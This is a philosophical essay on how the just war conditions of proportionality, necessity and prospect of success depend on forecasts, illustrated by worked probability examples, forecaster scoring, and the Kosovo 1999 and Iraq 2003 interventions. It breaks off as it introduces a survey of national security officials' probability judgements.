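# Proportionality and prospect of success when an intervener predicts better than states

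## What proportionality and prospect of success require of an intervener

Just war theory is the main Western tradition of thought about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Several of its conditions have little to do with results. A war must have a just cause, a legitimate authority must declare it, and the people who start it must have the right intention. Because war kills people and destroys the places they live in, the theory also has conditions about consequences. A war must have a fair chance of achieving its aim, it must do enough good to justify the harm, and there must be no less harmful way to get the same result.

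These conditions matter a great deal in humanitarian intervention, where an outsider (the intervener) uses force inside another society, without its government's consent, to stop genocide or some comparable wrong. Interveners have so far been states or coalitions of states. An intervener usually isn't fighting for its own survival, so its case for using force depends on what that force will do for other people, which someone has to predict before the fighting starts.

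Proportionality and prospect of success both depend on predicting a war's consequences, which states have often done badly. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), calls the empirical demands of these judgements "daunting", because before a war anyone can estimate its consequences only roughly. An advanced AI might foresee them far better than states do, which raises the question of what the same conditions would demand of it. Philosophers developed the conditions for human governments and have written very little about an AI as the intervener, so most conclusions about that case are inferences from arguments about states.

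### The conditions

Proportionality requires that the relevant good an action achieves be large enough to justify the harm it causes. A war with a just cause can still fail this condition. Hurka's example in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) is from 1968, when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. NATO had a just cause for defending the country by force, but doing so could have started a global nuclear war, and most people think it would therefore have been terribly wrong.

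Prospect of success requires that force be likely enough to achieve its just aim. A war with no real chance of stopping a massacre adds more deaths to those of the massacre and achieves nothing in return.

Necessity requires that no less harmful option would do as well. When applied to the decision to go to war, it is called last resort. Harm here means what Lazar, in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), calls morally weighted harm, which depends on who suffers it and how it comes about as well as on its size. A war can satisfy necessity or proportionality without satisfying the other. If diplomacy would have achieved the same goods, a war may be proportionate and still not be a last resort. If war is the only way to achieve them but would do too much harm, it is a last resort but disproportionate.

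All of this applies both to the decision to go to war and to each attack within it. The legal version for attacks, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, is worded in terms of prediction. It bans attacks that "may be expected to" cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage "anticipated".

Necessity requires the strangest forecasts, because they concern alternatives that nobody tried. An intervener needs reasonable grounds for believing that embargoes and talks would have failed, but it doesn't have to try every one first, according to the standard that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* quotes from an international commission's report. The commission's report also has the best-known account of what counts as a successful intervention.

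### What counts as success

The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, a panel that the Canadian government set up in 2000, listed six criteria for military intervention in its 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*. One of them was "reasonable prospects" of success, which the commission defined as "halting or averting the atrocities or suffering that triggered the intervention". It added that nobody may intervene if the consequences are likely to be worse than those of doing nothing, and its main example was an intervention that sets off a larger war. For that reason, it thought that force against any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would almost never meet the criteria. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the uncomfortable consequence that weak states are more exposed to justified intervention than strong ones, whatever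 their governments do.

(The labels can confuse. Under "proportional means" the commission asked for the smallest operation that would do the job, which is closer to necessity. The comparison with doing nothing, which is closer to proportionality, sits under "reasonable prospects".)

The commission counts an intervention as a success if the killing stops, even if the state then falls apart. Helal (2017), in *The Unknown Unknowns of Humanitarian War*, thinks this measure is wrong. He cites Libya, where the 2011 intervention averted what many feared would be a massacre but left behind a country of militias and arms traders. The commission did ask interveners for a genuine commitment to rebuild, but Helal objects that it left rebuilding out of its measure of success. He would count an intervention as a failure if it saved lives but caused greater regional or global insecurity.

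It is much easier to predict whether the killing will stop, perhaps within weeks, than whether a country will hold together for years while its neighbours and the great powers react. Helal thinks nobody could fully predict the second, and a forecaster who is excellent at the first could still be hopeless at it. "An 80 percent chance of success" therefore means little until the forecaster defines success and sets a date.

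Even under the commission's narrow definition, however, an intervener has to take later disasters into account. It has to weigh them when it assesses proportionality, as harms that the intervention causes.

### The baseline

An intervener measures the harm and good of an intervention against what would have happened without it. Hurka imagines a war to remove a brutal dictator that will kill 10,000 of the country's civilians. If the dictator stayed in power, he would kill 100,000. Hurka says the relevant fact about the war is that it saves a net 90,000 lives.

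Afghan civilian deaths in the war that began in 2001 should have been compared with the number of further people terrorists would have killed without the war. Many people made the easy mistake of comparing them with the 3,000 Americans killed on September 11, and hoped the count would stay below that. As Hurka points out, no war could save those 3,000 people.

Hurka also excludes from "what would have happened" any alternative in which the country acts wrongly. Suppose a country is considering a very destructive war with a trivial just cause, and would otherwise fight an even worse war with no just cause. Compared with what the country would really have done, the first war looks like an improvement, which Hurka finds absurd.

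Hurka's second case has two countries considering identical wars. One would otherwise spend the money on welfare for its poor, the other on tax breaks for its rich. If the baseline is what each country would otherwise have done, the generous country finds it harder to justify its war, only because it would have done more good at home. Hurka therefore compares a war with the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted. In 2005 he had used a simpler baseline, on which the country carries on as if no just cause had arisen. Mellow (2006), in *Counterfactuals and the proportionality criterion*, argued for a counterfactual baseline with a moral qualifier, and Hurka's later version cites Mellow.

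These refinements change little for most humanitarian interventions, because without the intervention the intervener would simply stay out and the killing would continue. But they do mean that a powerful intervener can't justify a bad intervention by pointing to something worse it would otherwise have done.

The baseline also stays hypothetical after the war is over, which matters for checking an intervener's forecasts. If the war worked, investigators can count the 10,000 dead, but they still have to estimate the other half of the proportionality calculation, the 100,000 people who would have died without the war.

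### Why harms caused weigh more

On Hurka's account of proportionality, nearly all kinds of harm weigh against a war, while only goods suitably connected to its just cause weigh for it. Harms also get more weight than benefits. Some just war theorists hold roughly the simpler view that a war is proportionate if its total good exceeds its total harm, but most of the recent philosophical literature on defensive killing supports Hurka.

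The reasoning starts from cases between individuals. Few people think it right to kill one innocent person to save two others. Many think it might be right to save a hundred, or a thousand. Behind this lie two distinctions: causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and harm that someone intends is harder to justify than harm that they merely foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) traces the extra weight to rights. An innocent person has a right not to be killed, and it doesn't lapse because killing them would help others. Overriding it takes a substantial disparity between the good and the harm. A small net gain isn't enough. (Attackers are different. They may have lost some of their protection, so harm to them counts for less.)

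An intervener that bombs a militia kills any civilians who die in the bombing, but one that stays out allows the militia's victims to die without killing them. Because of this difference, an intervener can't simply subtract the number of civilians it kills from the number of victims it saves.

Hurka gives no figure for how much more the deaths an intervener causes should count than the benefits. He says only that deaths it foresees but doesn't intend count "somewhat more". Intended deaths have to count much more. He describes a country that could save 100,000 of its civilians from terrorists only by bombing foreign cities and deliberately killing 10,000 people, and reports that many just war theorists would call this wrong. Taken literally, that implies a weight of at least ten. But Hurka distrusts this sort of precision, and remarks in his 2005 article that there is obviously no formula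 on which, say, 2.7 enemy lives equal one of ours.

### An example with numbers

An example with hypothetical numbers still helps. This one adds a chance of failure to Hurka's figures. An intervention will kill 10,000 civilians as a side effect, whether or not it works. If it works, it will save 100,000 people whom a regime would otherwise kill. If it fails, it will save nobody. Each death it causes counts seven times as much as each death it prevents. No source proposes that weight, and it is probably more than Hurka would require for unintended deaths.

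Write p for the chance that the intervention works. The expected number of lives saved is p × 100,000. The weighted harm is 7 × 10,000, or 70,000. The intervention is proportionate only if

p × 100,000 > 70,000,

which means that p must exceed 0.7. At a chance of 0.8 it passes. At 0.6 it fails, although on a plain count of lives it would still be expected to save 60,000 people at a cost of 10,000.

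The threshold rises with the weight given to harms caused. If they counted no more than deaths prevented, a chance above 0.1 would be enough. With a weight of five the intervener needs more than 0.5, and with a weight of ten even certainty is not enough. We can therefore be unsure whether an intervention is proportionate for two reasons, which Hurka also distinguishes: the empirical difficulty of knowing the consequences and the moral difficulty of comparing them. If a forecaster established that p is exactly 0.75, someone who weighs harms at seven should accept the intervention and someone who weighs them at eight should reject it, and further forecasting would not settle their disagreement.

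The empirical half still matters. The political theorist Michael Walzer, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks proportionality is a "gross truth", too coarse to separate most actual cases. A better forecaster could reduce the part of that coarseness that comes from not knowing p.

The example also depends on a second forecast, that the 100,000 would all die without the intervention. Suppose instead that there is a one in four chance that the regime is bluffing and would kill nobody. Then a successful intervention saves 75,000 people on average, and p has to exceed about 0.93. An intervener can therefore be right about its own military prospects and still go badly wrong because it misjudged what the regime would do.

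### Whether success needs a condition of its own

Hurka treats the chance of success as one of the inputs to proportionality. On his view, a war with no chance of achieving anything good is disproportionate because its destruction serves no purpose. A war with a small chance is also disproportionate, because its expected harm is excessive compared with its expected good. Hurka argues that any plausible view of proportionality has to take account of probabilities, which makes a separate success condition redundant.

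To test this, suppose the regime is about to kill ten million people, with everything else as before. The threshold probability of success drops to 0.007, so an intervention with a one in a hundred chance of success counts as proportionate. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, the intervener will kill 10,000 people for nothing. Anyone who thinks this should be forbidden, or at least needs further defence, wants a minimum probability of success that proportionality alone doesn't set.

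Harbour, in *Reasonable probability of success as a moral criterion* (2011), argues that the condition makes a contribution of its own. She would make it less vague by stating it in terms of "probability" instead of "hope" or "chance" and by raising the standard of evidence. She widens success to include morally defensible aims that a fighter can achieve without winning militarily. She also argues that the criterion, unlike any other in just war theory, requires decision makers to accept moral responsibility for the losses that a possible failure would bring. An expected-value sum only averages those losses in with everything else. Kieran McInerney, in a thesis on the criterion, also denies that proportionality makes it redundant.

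Others would drop the prospect-of-success condition. Much of their case comes from wars of self-defence, and Ukraine is now the usual example. When Russia invaded in 2022, experts forecast that Kyiv would fall within the week, according to Lawfare's *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?*. Ukraine was still fighting a year later, but if its leaders had applied the condition to those forecasts, they would have had to conclude that they weren't allowed to fight.

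The condition may not suit a country under attack, or the forecasts may simply have been bad. Uniacke, in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* (2014), notes that on the prevailing view people may defend themselves even when their chances are low, but she defends a stricter rule for war based on the nature of political authority. Morkevičius, in *Likelihood of Success, the Science of War, and the False Security* (2024), raises both problems. She doubts the value of the principle, especially for defensive wars, and thinks we know so little about what decides the outcome and length of wars that a scientific-sounding test may distort moral reasoning.

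Her first complaint has less force against an intervener, which can normally decline to intervene. Her second applies fully to interveners, but it rests on a premise about how well people can forecast wars, and that premise would fail if an intervener could estimate the odds. The dispute matters in practice when the stakes are enormous and the odds are poor, but not at a threshold of 0.7, because odds that good would satisfy any reasonable minimum.

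### What the evidence supports and how things are

Whether p exceeds 0.7 depends on the standpoint from which one judges it. Lazar distinguishes two standpoints for judging a use of force. The evidence-relative standpoint is that of a reasonable person in the agent's position, with the evidence available there. The fact-relative standpoint is that of an observer who knows all the facts. Hurka makes much the same distinction between "subjective" and "objective" versions of proportionality.

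Suppose the evidence supports a 0.8 chance of success, but the intervener goes in and fails. The intervention was proportionate relative to the evidence but not relative to the facts, since 10,000 people died and nobody was saved. Now suppose the evidence supports only a 0.3 chance, but a reckless intervener goes in anyway and succeeds. This intervention was proportionate relative to the facts but not relative to the evidence.

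The evidence-relative test depends on what the evidence supports, whatever the intervener believes. A government sincerely convinced of its estimate of 0.9 fails the test if a reasonable reading of its intelligence supports 0.5. Lazar leaves open what makes a reading reasonable and when evidence counts as available. The fact-relative standpoint still involves some probabilities. Hurka points out that even the objective version requires estimates of how great an evil the war prevented and what the alternatives not chosen would have done.

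### How to score a forecaster

If an intervener's permission to use force depends on its probability estimates, people will want to know how accurate those estimates are. A single outcome is weak evidence of their accuracy. One failure doesn't refute an estimate that an intervention had a 0.8 chance of success, because interventions with that chance should fail one time in five.

Probability forecasts are usually assessed by looking at many of them together. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities it states. An overconfident forecaster states probabilities closer to certainty than the results justify. An intervener that says 0.8 when the true rate is 0.6 will carry out interventions that ought to fail the test in the example, while sincerely believing that they pass.

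The Brier score measures a forecaster's accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each event and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. For a forecast that an intervention will succeed, the outcome is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't.

| Stated chance | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
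| 0.9 | success (1) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | failure (0) | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | success (1) | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The squares add up to 0.81, so the Brier score is 0.27. Someone who knew nothing and said 0.5 every time would score 0.25. This forecaster leaned the right way in two cases out of three and still did slightly worse than that, because squaring punishes confident mistakes so heavily. Had the middle forecast been 0.7, the score would have been 0.22. (And at 0.7 the intervention wouldn't have cleared the threshold, so the 10,000 would have lived.)

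Squaring also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21 from saying so, and a worse score of 0.25 from exaggerating to 0.9. This holds only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the score, which may not be true of someone who wants to go to war.

Calibration alone isn't enough, because a calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell which interventions are more likely to succeed. Suppose 60 percent of interventions like the one in the example would succeed. A forecaster who says 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated, but 0.6 is below the threshold, so no intervention goes ahead. A second forecaster says 0.9 for half of the cases and 0.3 for the other half, and these match the actual success rates in the two groups. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is better, at 0.15 against 0.24, and on her forecasts half of the interventions are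 proportionate.

If a forecaster repeatedly gives a 70% chance to events that happen 60% of the time, it takes about a hundred such forecasts to clearly distinguish the overconfidence from bad luck. There have been far fewer than a hundred comparable humanitarian interventions, so an intervener's record would have to come largely from other kinds of question.

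## Kosovo 1999 and Iraq 2003: what the interveners expected and what happened

Leaders' expectations before the wars in Kosovo and Iraq are well documented, with dates. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to protect the ethnic Albanian majority in Kosovo, then a Serbian province. In 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq.

Of the two wars, only Kosovo is a clear case of humanitarian intervention. The American and British governments argued for invading Iraq mainly because they believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and people still dispute whether his cruelty to Iraqis could have justified the war. This section includes Iraq because the interveners' forecasts can be compared with what happened.

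### Kosovo

By March 1999 Serb forces under Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, had been fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army, a small guerrilla force, for a year, and nearly 2,000 people had died. Milosevic would not accept a NATO-led peacekeeping force in Kosovo, and NATO began bombing on 24 March. That day the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, told a television interviewer, "I don't see this as a long-term operation" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine).

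Officials seem to have believed this themselves, and not to have said it only to reassure the public. According to Brookings' *Winning Ugly* (2016), a history of the war that draws on interviews with key officials, the US government generally expected the strikes to last a few days, or a couple of weeks at most, but the bombing lasted 78 days. The government had prepared for a short campaign. It had made available about a third of the aircraft it would eventually use, and it had moved its only nearby aircraft carrier out of the Mediterranean days before the strikes began.

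"A short campaign" could also mean either that Milosevic would give in quickly or that NATO would stop quickly without having achieved anything, as the United States and Britain had done after four days of bombing Iraq the previous December. In *The Path to Crisis*, a reconstruction of the decisions from interviews and internal documents, Gellman (1999) quotes an American policymaker who suspected that US intelligence, like Milosevic himself, had expected NATO to stop quickly. The intelligence reports were little help in choosing between the two outcomes. In late January, the CIA thought Milosevic might assume he could absorb a limited attack. In February, analysts suggested that he might accept a large NATO ground force if he could save face, or that he would concede just enough to avoid being bombed.

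During the campaign, Serb forces expelled some 800,000 ethnic Albanians from Kosovo and displaced hundreds of thousands more within it. They killed up to 10,000 people.

American officials had predicted part of this. Shortly before the war Albright asked her policy planning staff to look for unpleasant scenarios that nobody had fully considered. Their five-page memo, titled "Surprises", included a massive Serb offensive touched off by the bombing. On 16 March the CIA alerted senior officials that a Serb offensive was imminent. But Gellman reports that officials assumed Milosevic would try to wipe out the guerrillas, which he boasted he could do in five to seven days. They didn't foresee that he would try to empty the province of Albanians, so they made no military plans to stop him. BBC News' *Kosovo campaign 'illegal', say MPs* (2000) reported that a committee of British MPs later called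 this failure a "serious misjudgement" but thought the intervention morally justified.

The memo was a weak forecast. It listed the Serb offensive with other worries, such as the Albanians going back on the peace deal or Russia sending military aid to Belgrade, and Gellman mentions no probabilities for any of them. A 5 percent chance of a massive offensive calls for very different preparations than a 60 percent chance. Without probabilities, nobody can score such a list for accuracy, and its writers can later point to whichever item came true.

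It is harder to establish whether the bombing caused the expulsions than whether anyone predicted them. A report quoted in the House of Lords (Hansard 2000) described attacks on populated areas as sporadic before 24 March and widespread afterwards. The bombing may not explain that change, because international monitors had left Kosovo on 20 March and, according to intelligence estimates, the Serb offensive had begun on 18 March, six days before the first bombs. According to Brookings, without NATO's war Milosevic would at best have driven out hundreds of thousands of people permanently, but more slowly. If so, the bombing changed the speed and perhaps the brutality of expulsions that would have happened anyway.

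Nearly all of the displaced Albanians went home within weeks of the war's end, and Brookings counts the intervention as a success compared with what would have happened otherwise. That judgment is less certain if only deaths are counted. NATO's bombs accidentally killed about 500 civilians. At the weight of seven used in the earlier example, the war was proportionate only if it prevented at least 3,500 deaths, meaning that Serb forces would otherwise have killed at least 13,500 people instead of the 10,000 they did kill. Brookings thinks that without the war they might have killed far more than 10,000, or might have killed fewer. The case for the war therefore rests mostly on the return of the refugees and the end of Serb rule.

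NATO also came close to losing. Brookings argues that if Milosevic had kept his forces in check, NATO would probably have bombed for a few days and then given up. The expulsions, which NATO's leaders had failed to predict, made them determined to win. So one can think that the results justified the intervention and still think that NATO's leaders had no good grounds for expecting those results in March, given their plan and the evidence they had.

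### Iraq

In August 2002 planners at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, prepared slides for briefings to President George W. Bush and his advisers. *Top Secret Polo Step* (Battle and Blanton 2007) published the slides after a freedom of information request. The planners expected the phase after the fighting to last "months" and assumed that only 5,000 American troops would remain in Iraq by December 2006. About 140,000 were there that month (Salon 2007), and in January 2007 Bush announced that he was sending 21,500 more.

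The slides were top secret, so they weren't meant to sell the war to voters. Salon notes in their defence that they were based on the assumption that the State Department would promote a credible provisional government before the invasion, which later decisions by the administration undercut. But an intervener also has to predict its own conduct. If a forecast depends on the intervener's government doing something difficult, the forecast is no more likely to come true than the government is to do it.

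Estimates of the war's cost varied more. In September 2002 Lawrence Lindsey, the president's chief economic adviser, gave a figure that the budget director, Mitchell Daniels, called "very, very, high", according to the House Budget Committee Democratic staff's *Lindsey is in the Ball Park* (2002). Daniels gave a much lower estimate on 31 December, according to MEES's *Bush Administration Official Lowers Cost Estimate Of Iraq War To $50-60Bn* (2003). Three weeks before the invasion, during an argument in Congress, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, declined to give a single figure, according to Schmitt's *Pentagon Contradicts General on Iraq Occupation Force's Size* (2003). Taxpayers for Common Sense, a nongovernmental group, expected the war to cost far more than any of these officials did.

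| Date | Forecaster | Estimate, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | Lindsey | 100 to 200 |
| 31 December 2002 | Daniels | 50 to 60 |
| February 2003 | Pentagon budget specialists, in press reports | 60 to 95 (for one fiscal year) |
| 27 February 2003 | Wolfowitz | 10 to 100, depending on the scenario |
| 2003 | Taxpayers for Common Sense | 170 to 550 (over ten years) |

By February 2007 the government had spent or requested $523 billion, according to the Senate Budget Committee Democratic staff (2007). In 2014 the Congressional Research Service put the cost of military operations in Iraq at $815 billion (cited in The National, 2023). A broader count by the Costs of War project at Brown University came to nearly $1.8 trillion, and the project expects $2.89 trillion by 2050 once it includes care for veterans and the later fighting in Iraq and Syria. Army Times (2023) reported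 these totals, along with the project's count of more than 550,000 dead. Neta Crawford, one of the project's directors, recalled that the administration had promised a quick victory with few casualties.

Every estimate in the table was too low. The war cost four times the top of Lindsey's range, even though his colleagues had treated him as an alarmist. Wolfowitz's case is the most instructive because it shows that a forecaster can admit to being uncertain and still be overconfident, by giving too narrow a range. By Schmitt's account, he told Congress that nobody could know what the war would require until American forces were in Iraq, and gave a range whose upper end was ten times its lower end. The war still cost about eight times the upper end, though this comparison is rough because some of the figures under discussion covered only the first year.

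His superior, Donald Rumsfeld, refused to publish even ranges, on the grounds that they were "not useful".

### The warnings that leaders set aside

Some officials had estimated the number of troops much more accurately. On 25 February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that securing Iraq after the war would take "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Huge Postwar Force Seen* (2003). Two days later Wolfowitz called such estimates "wildly off the mark". Pentagon officials expected the number to be closer to 100,000. Wolfowitz argued that Iraq had no history of ethnic strife like Bosnia's or Kosovo's, that Iraqis would welcome the Americans if they didn't stay too long, and that even countries opposed to the war, like France, would help rebuild the country.

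The United States eventually used 148,000 troops. An official Army history, quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, concludes that this force was large enough to destroy Saddam's regime but not to replace it with the kind of state the United States wanted. This supports Shinseki's estimate but does not prove it. It was in effect a causal forecast, a prediction of the difference an action would make, and the United States never sent the several hundred thousand soldiers needed to test it. In a 1999 war game called Desert Crossing, the military had assumed 400,000 troops, and by Battle and Blanton's account the result was still a mess.

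The intelligence agencies gave more detailed warnings. In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American agencies, produced two papers on what would follow an invasion. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush was told twice of Iraq challenges* describes them, drawing on a 2007 Senate report. The analysts expected that building a democracy would be long, difficult and probably turbulent. They thought Iraqis would settle scores with one another unless the occupying forces prevented it, that Iran would try to shape the new Iraq, and that al-Qaeda would probably use the war to step up its attacks. The list of officials who received these predictions ran to 81 pages and included Bush's deputy national security adviser. Martin writes in *Intelligence Failure* that the administration also failed to take account of CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts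 who had suggested that Iraq would need a large American force for a long time.

Shortly before the report came out, Bush answered that "we were warned about a lot of things", some of which happened and some of which didn't. Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on the committee, likewise complained that the report picked out the warnings that seemed important in retrospect. This is a reasonable complaint about method, since a fair test would score every prediction in the two papers, using the probability attached to each. At least one prediction was wrong. The analysts expected the worldwide terrorist threat to rise after the invasion and then decline within three to five years, but by 2007 it hadn't declined. The same intelligence community had also been badly mistaken about Iraq's weapons, so a president had some reason to doubt it.

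But the administration built its case for war on the agencies' assessments of Iraq's weapons, while making little use of their assessments of what would happen after the war. Senator Dianne Feinstein, quoted in The Nation, thought the pre-war work on post-war Iraq was generally of high quality and that policymakers had failed to act on it. If she is right, the forecasting failure came partly from how policymakers chose among forecasts. The January papers still count under the evidence-relative test, because they were part of the available evidence whether or not senior officials gave them any weight.

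It also limits what better forecasting could do for a state. A more accurate forecaster in 2003 would have given the same officials one more estimate to accept or dismiss. If an AI were the intervener, the same system would forecast and decide, though it could still give too little weight to its own unwelcome predictions.

### How deciding on war raises confidence

Psychologists have found that most people overrate their own abilities and their control over events, which may partly explain why leaders prefer the hopeful forecast. In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), the political scientist Dominic Johnson argues that evolution favoured these "positive illusions" because confident people fought harder and bluffed better, and that in modern leaders they help cause wars that at least one side has misjudged.

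Johnson and Tierney (2011), in *The Rubicon Theory of War*, think that states' confidence changes over time. States at peace often fear one another, yet the same governments are full of optimism on the eve of war. In 1914 and again in 2003, confidence in victory grew as the fighting drew closer. The approach of a war doesn't by itself improve anyone's chances of winning, and a general tendency to overrate oneself doesn't explain why confidence would change, so the rise needs another explanation.

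Their explanation is named after the Rubicon, the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army in 49 BC, making war with Rome inevitable. People who are still choosing among options are in a "deliberative" mind-set and weigh costs and risks fairly impartially. Once they have chosen, they switch to an "implemental" mind-set. They concentrate on carrying out the plan, ignore evidence against it, and come to believe they control things that nobody controls. In ordinary life this helps people finish what they start. In a government preparing for war it produces ambitious plans with little provision for failure, like the offensives that Austria-Hungary, France, Germany and Russia all launched in 1914 without preparing for a long war.

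The Belfer Center's *Crossing the Rubicon*, a summary of the theory for policymakers, suggests that someone play devil's advocate once leaders have adopted a policy, and recommends that governments write war plans long before they expect to use them. It suggests that the Iraq war might have cost less if the United States had used its older plan for 400,000 troops.

The history of the Iraq plan only partly fits the theory. The contingency plan of 1998 called for more than 380,000 troops. In December 2001, a month after Bush asked for an update, General Tommy Franks presented a version with 275,000, and by April 2002 he was proposing to start the war with 180,000. The force shrank as war became more likely, which is what Johnson and Tierney would expect. But the theory does not obviously explain why Rumsfeld, who had been pressing for a leaner force, essentially endorsed a plan for a larger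 one at the end of 2002, only months before the invasion.

A more general difficulty is telling whether deciding on war makes leaders confident or confidence leads them to decide on war. Mobilising an army can also improve its actual chances. Researchers can separate these effects in the experiments behind the psychological model, but they are very hard to separate in the history of a war.

Even unbiased interveners would tend to be disappointed. Suppose ten possible interventions each have a 0.6 chance of success, and analysts' estimates scatter evenly around the truth, from 0.4 to 0.8. A government that acts only when the estimate is above 0.7 will carry out only interventions that its analysts overrated. Anyone who later studies those wars will find overconfidence in every one, although the estimates were right on average across all ten cases. So a collection of failed wars can't show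 how overconfident officials are in general. Measuring that requires a large set of forecasts not selected for their consequences, such as the 60,000 judgements by national security officials discussed in the next section.

### Forecasts that were too gloomy

States and experts have also made large errors in the other direction. Before the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, analysts and politicians in the United States warned of thousands of American deaths, and some feared as many as 10,000, but about 150 Americans died in combat. In 2022, experts wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within a week.

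The Ukrainian case is hard to explain as self-flattery. Russian planners and many Western experts both overrated Russia and underrated Ukraine. The planners' error might well have come from positive illusions about their own army, but the Western experts had no reason to flatter the Russian army.

NATO's leaders underestimated both Milosevic and how much their own voters would tolerate. The second mistake caused some of NATO's weakness in the first weeks. President Clinton ruled out a ground war on the first day, and NATO aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid losses, which made it harder to hit the Serb units that were carrying out the expulsions. Most American polls showed majorities in favour of the air campaign, and the alliance lost no one in combat, though two American pilots died in a training accident.

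States seem to be overconfident about war, but they are not always too optimistic, since a pessimistic forecast can also be overconfident. The expert who was certain that Kyiv would fall was overconfident in the same sense as a planner who was certain that 5,000 troops would be enough.

Overly pessimistic predictions probably attract less notice than they should. If a government stays out of a massacre because it wrongly predicts a bloody failure, nobody learns that the prediction was wrong, and the victims are remembered as people no one could have saved. An intervener with much better foresight would presumably find some of these mistakes too, and would be permitted to use force in some cases where states have held back.

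### When a war has already cost more than predicted

Two weeks into the bombing, NATO had used up the time its leaders had expected to need and had to decide whether to go on. Moellendorf (2015), in *Ending Wars*, argues that deciding whether to continue a war is distinct from deciding whether to start one. The same conditions apply, but the facts that determine whether they are met may have changed. A war that was proportionate at the outset can become hopeless. A war that a country should never have begun, because it hadn't seriously tried diplomacy, can be right to continue if diplomacy is no longer possible and defeat would leave everyone worse off. Someone who opposed the invasion of Iraq could consistently have opposed a quick withdrawal.

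In Moellendorf's main example, achieving the just cause is worth at most 10,000 killings, and a reasonable forecast puts the war's death toll below that number. Then freak weather makes the attacks less accurate. When the war is 90 percent complete, it has already killed 10,000 people, and a new forecast, also reasonable, is that finishing it will kill 1,000 more. May the intervener continue?

On one view it may not, because the total would exceed what the cause was worth, and the cause has not become more valuable by being harder to achieve. On another view the 10,000 are dead whatever happens now, so the only question is whether the last tenth of the goal is worth 1,000 more deaths. Moellendorf sets out the reasoning behind the second view with a formula from ordinary prudence. Let B be the benefit of finishing a project, C₁ the costs so far and C₂ the costs still to come, with costs written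 as negative numbers. Finishing is better than stopping if

B + C₁ + C₂ > C₁.

The past costs appear on both sides and cancel out, which leaves B + C₂ > 0. The philosopher David Rodin thinks moral reasoning about war can sometimes work the same way. He accepts that the war as a whole may then be wrong even though each decision to continue it was permissible.

Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, supports the forward-looking view with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In this example, killing up to three people to save the five is proportionate, but killing four is not. The bystander pulls the switch, which malfunctions and explodes, killing three people nearby. There is time to repair it and try again. Trying again is proportionate if only the one further death counts, but not if the three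 earlier deaths count too, because the total would then be four. Moellendorf replies that the example gives no compelling reason to leave out the first three deaths.

Moellendorf's more damaging objection is that the forward-looking view sets no limit on total deaths. If the intervener kills its 1,000 and the weather again leaves the goal one tenth short, the view would permit another 1,000 deaths to achieve the last tenth. After ten such rounds 20,000 people are dead, twice as many as the whole cause could justify, though every round was permissible when it began. He doubts that a rule with this result is a conception of proportionality at all.

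The objection has most force against an intervener that forecasts badly. If each forecast of success within the next 1,000 deaths had a 0.9 chance of being right, and the rounds were independent, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about one in ten billion. After even three failures in a row, an intervener should conclude that its estimate of 0.9 was wrong. Past deaths can therefore count as evidence about the forecaster's reliability, even for someone who thinks they should not count in judging proportionality. In Moellendorf's account, neither Rodin nor McMahan makes this argument, but it would give the forward-looking view a stopping point in practice.

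In Kosovo the two views would probably have agreed. By mid-April about two thirds of Kosovo's 1.6 million Albanians were homeless. NATO's own bombs had killed relatively few people, so counting past deaths would have used up little of any plausible budget, and stopping would have abandoned the people NATO had gone to war to protect. NATO's aim had also changed, from bringing Milosevic back to negotiations to getting the refugees home. Moellendorf holds that when the cause of a war changes, the intervener must reassess proportionality, necessity and the prospect of success.

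He applies similar reasoning to a war that goes better than predicted, as the 1991 war did for the Americans. If a war is half over and has caused only a fifth of the deaths that proportionality allowed, the intervener may not treat the other four fifths as permitted in the second half. If it could finish the war with deaths at the same rate, any killing beyond that would be unnecessary, even if the total stayed proportionate.

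Moellendorf holds that when a war ought to end, the intervener must end it with all due haste, but must also pursue whatever part of a just cause it still can and keep the moral costs of ending the war as low as possible. These duties can conflict, because preventing gross violations of human rights may justify a delay in leaving. An intervener that has accepted that it must withdraw therefore still has to predict what will happen to civilians after its troops leave.

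## A test of 60,000 judgements by national security officials

Scholars disagree about whether national security officials are overconfident. Realists in international relations usually assume that officials judge uncertainty rationally, because states have much to lose by getting it wrong. Political psychologists expect overconfidence, while others expect officials to be too cautious because their profession discourages taking risks in analysis. Jeffrey Friedman (2025) tested these expectations in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, using the largest public collection of probability estimates by such officials.

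Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College or the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to take a graduate degree at such an institution. About three quarters were serving in the military, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most cohorts more than 90 percent of the students took part, so the results don't come only from officials who like answering surveys.

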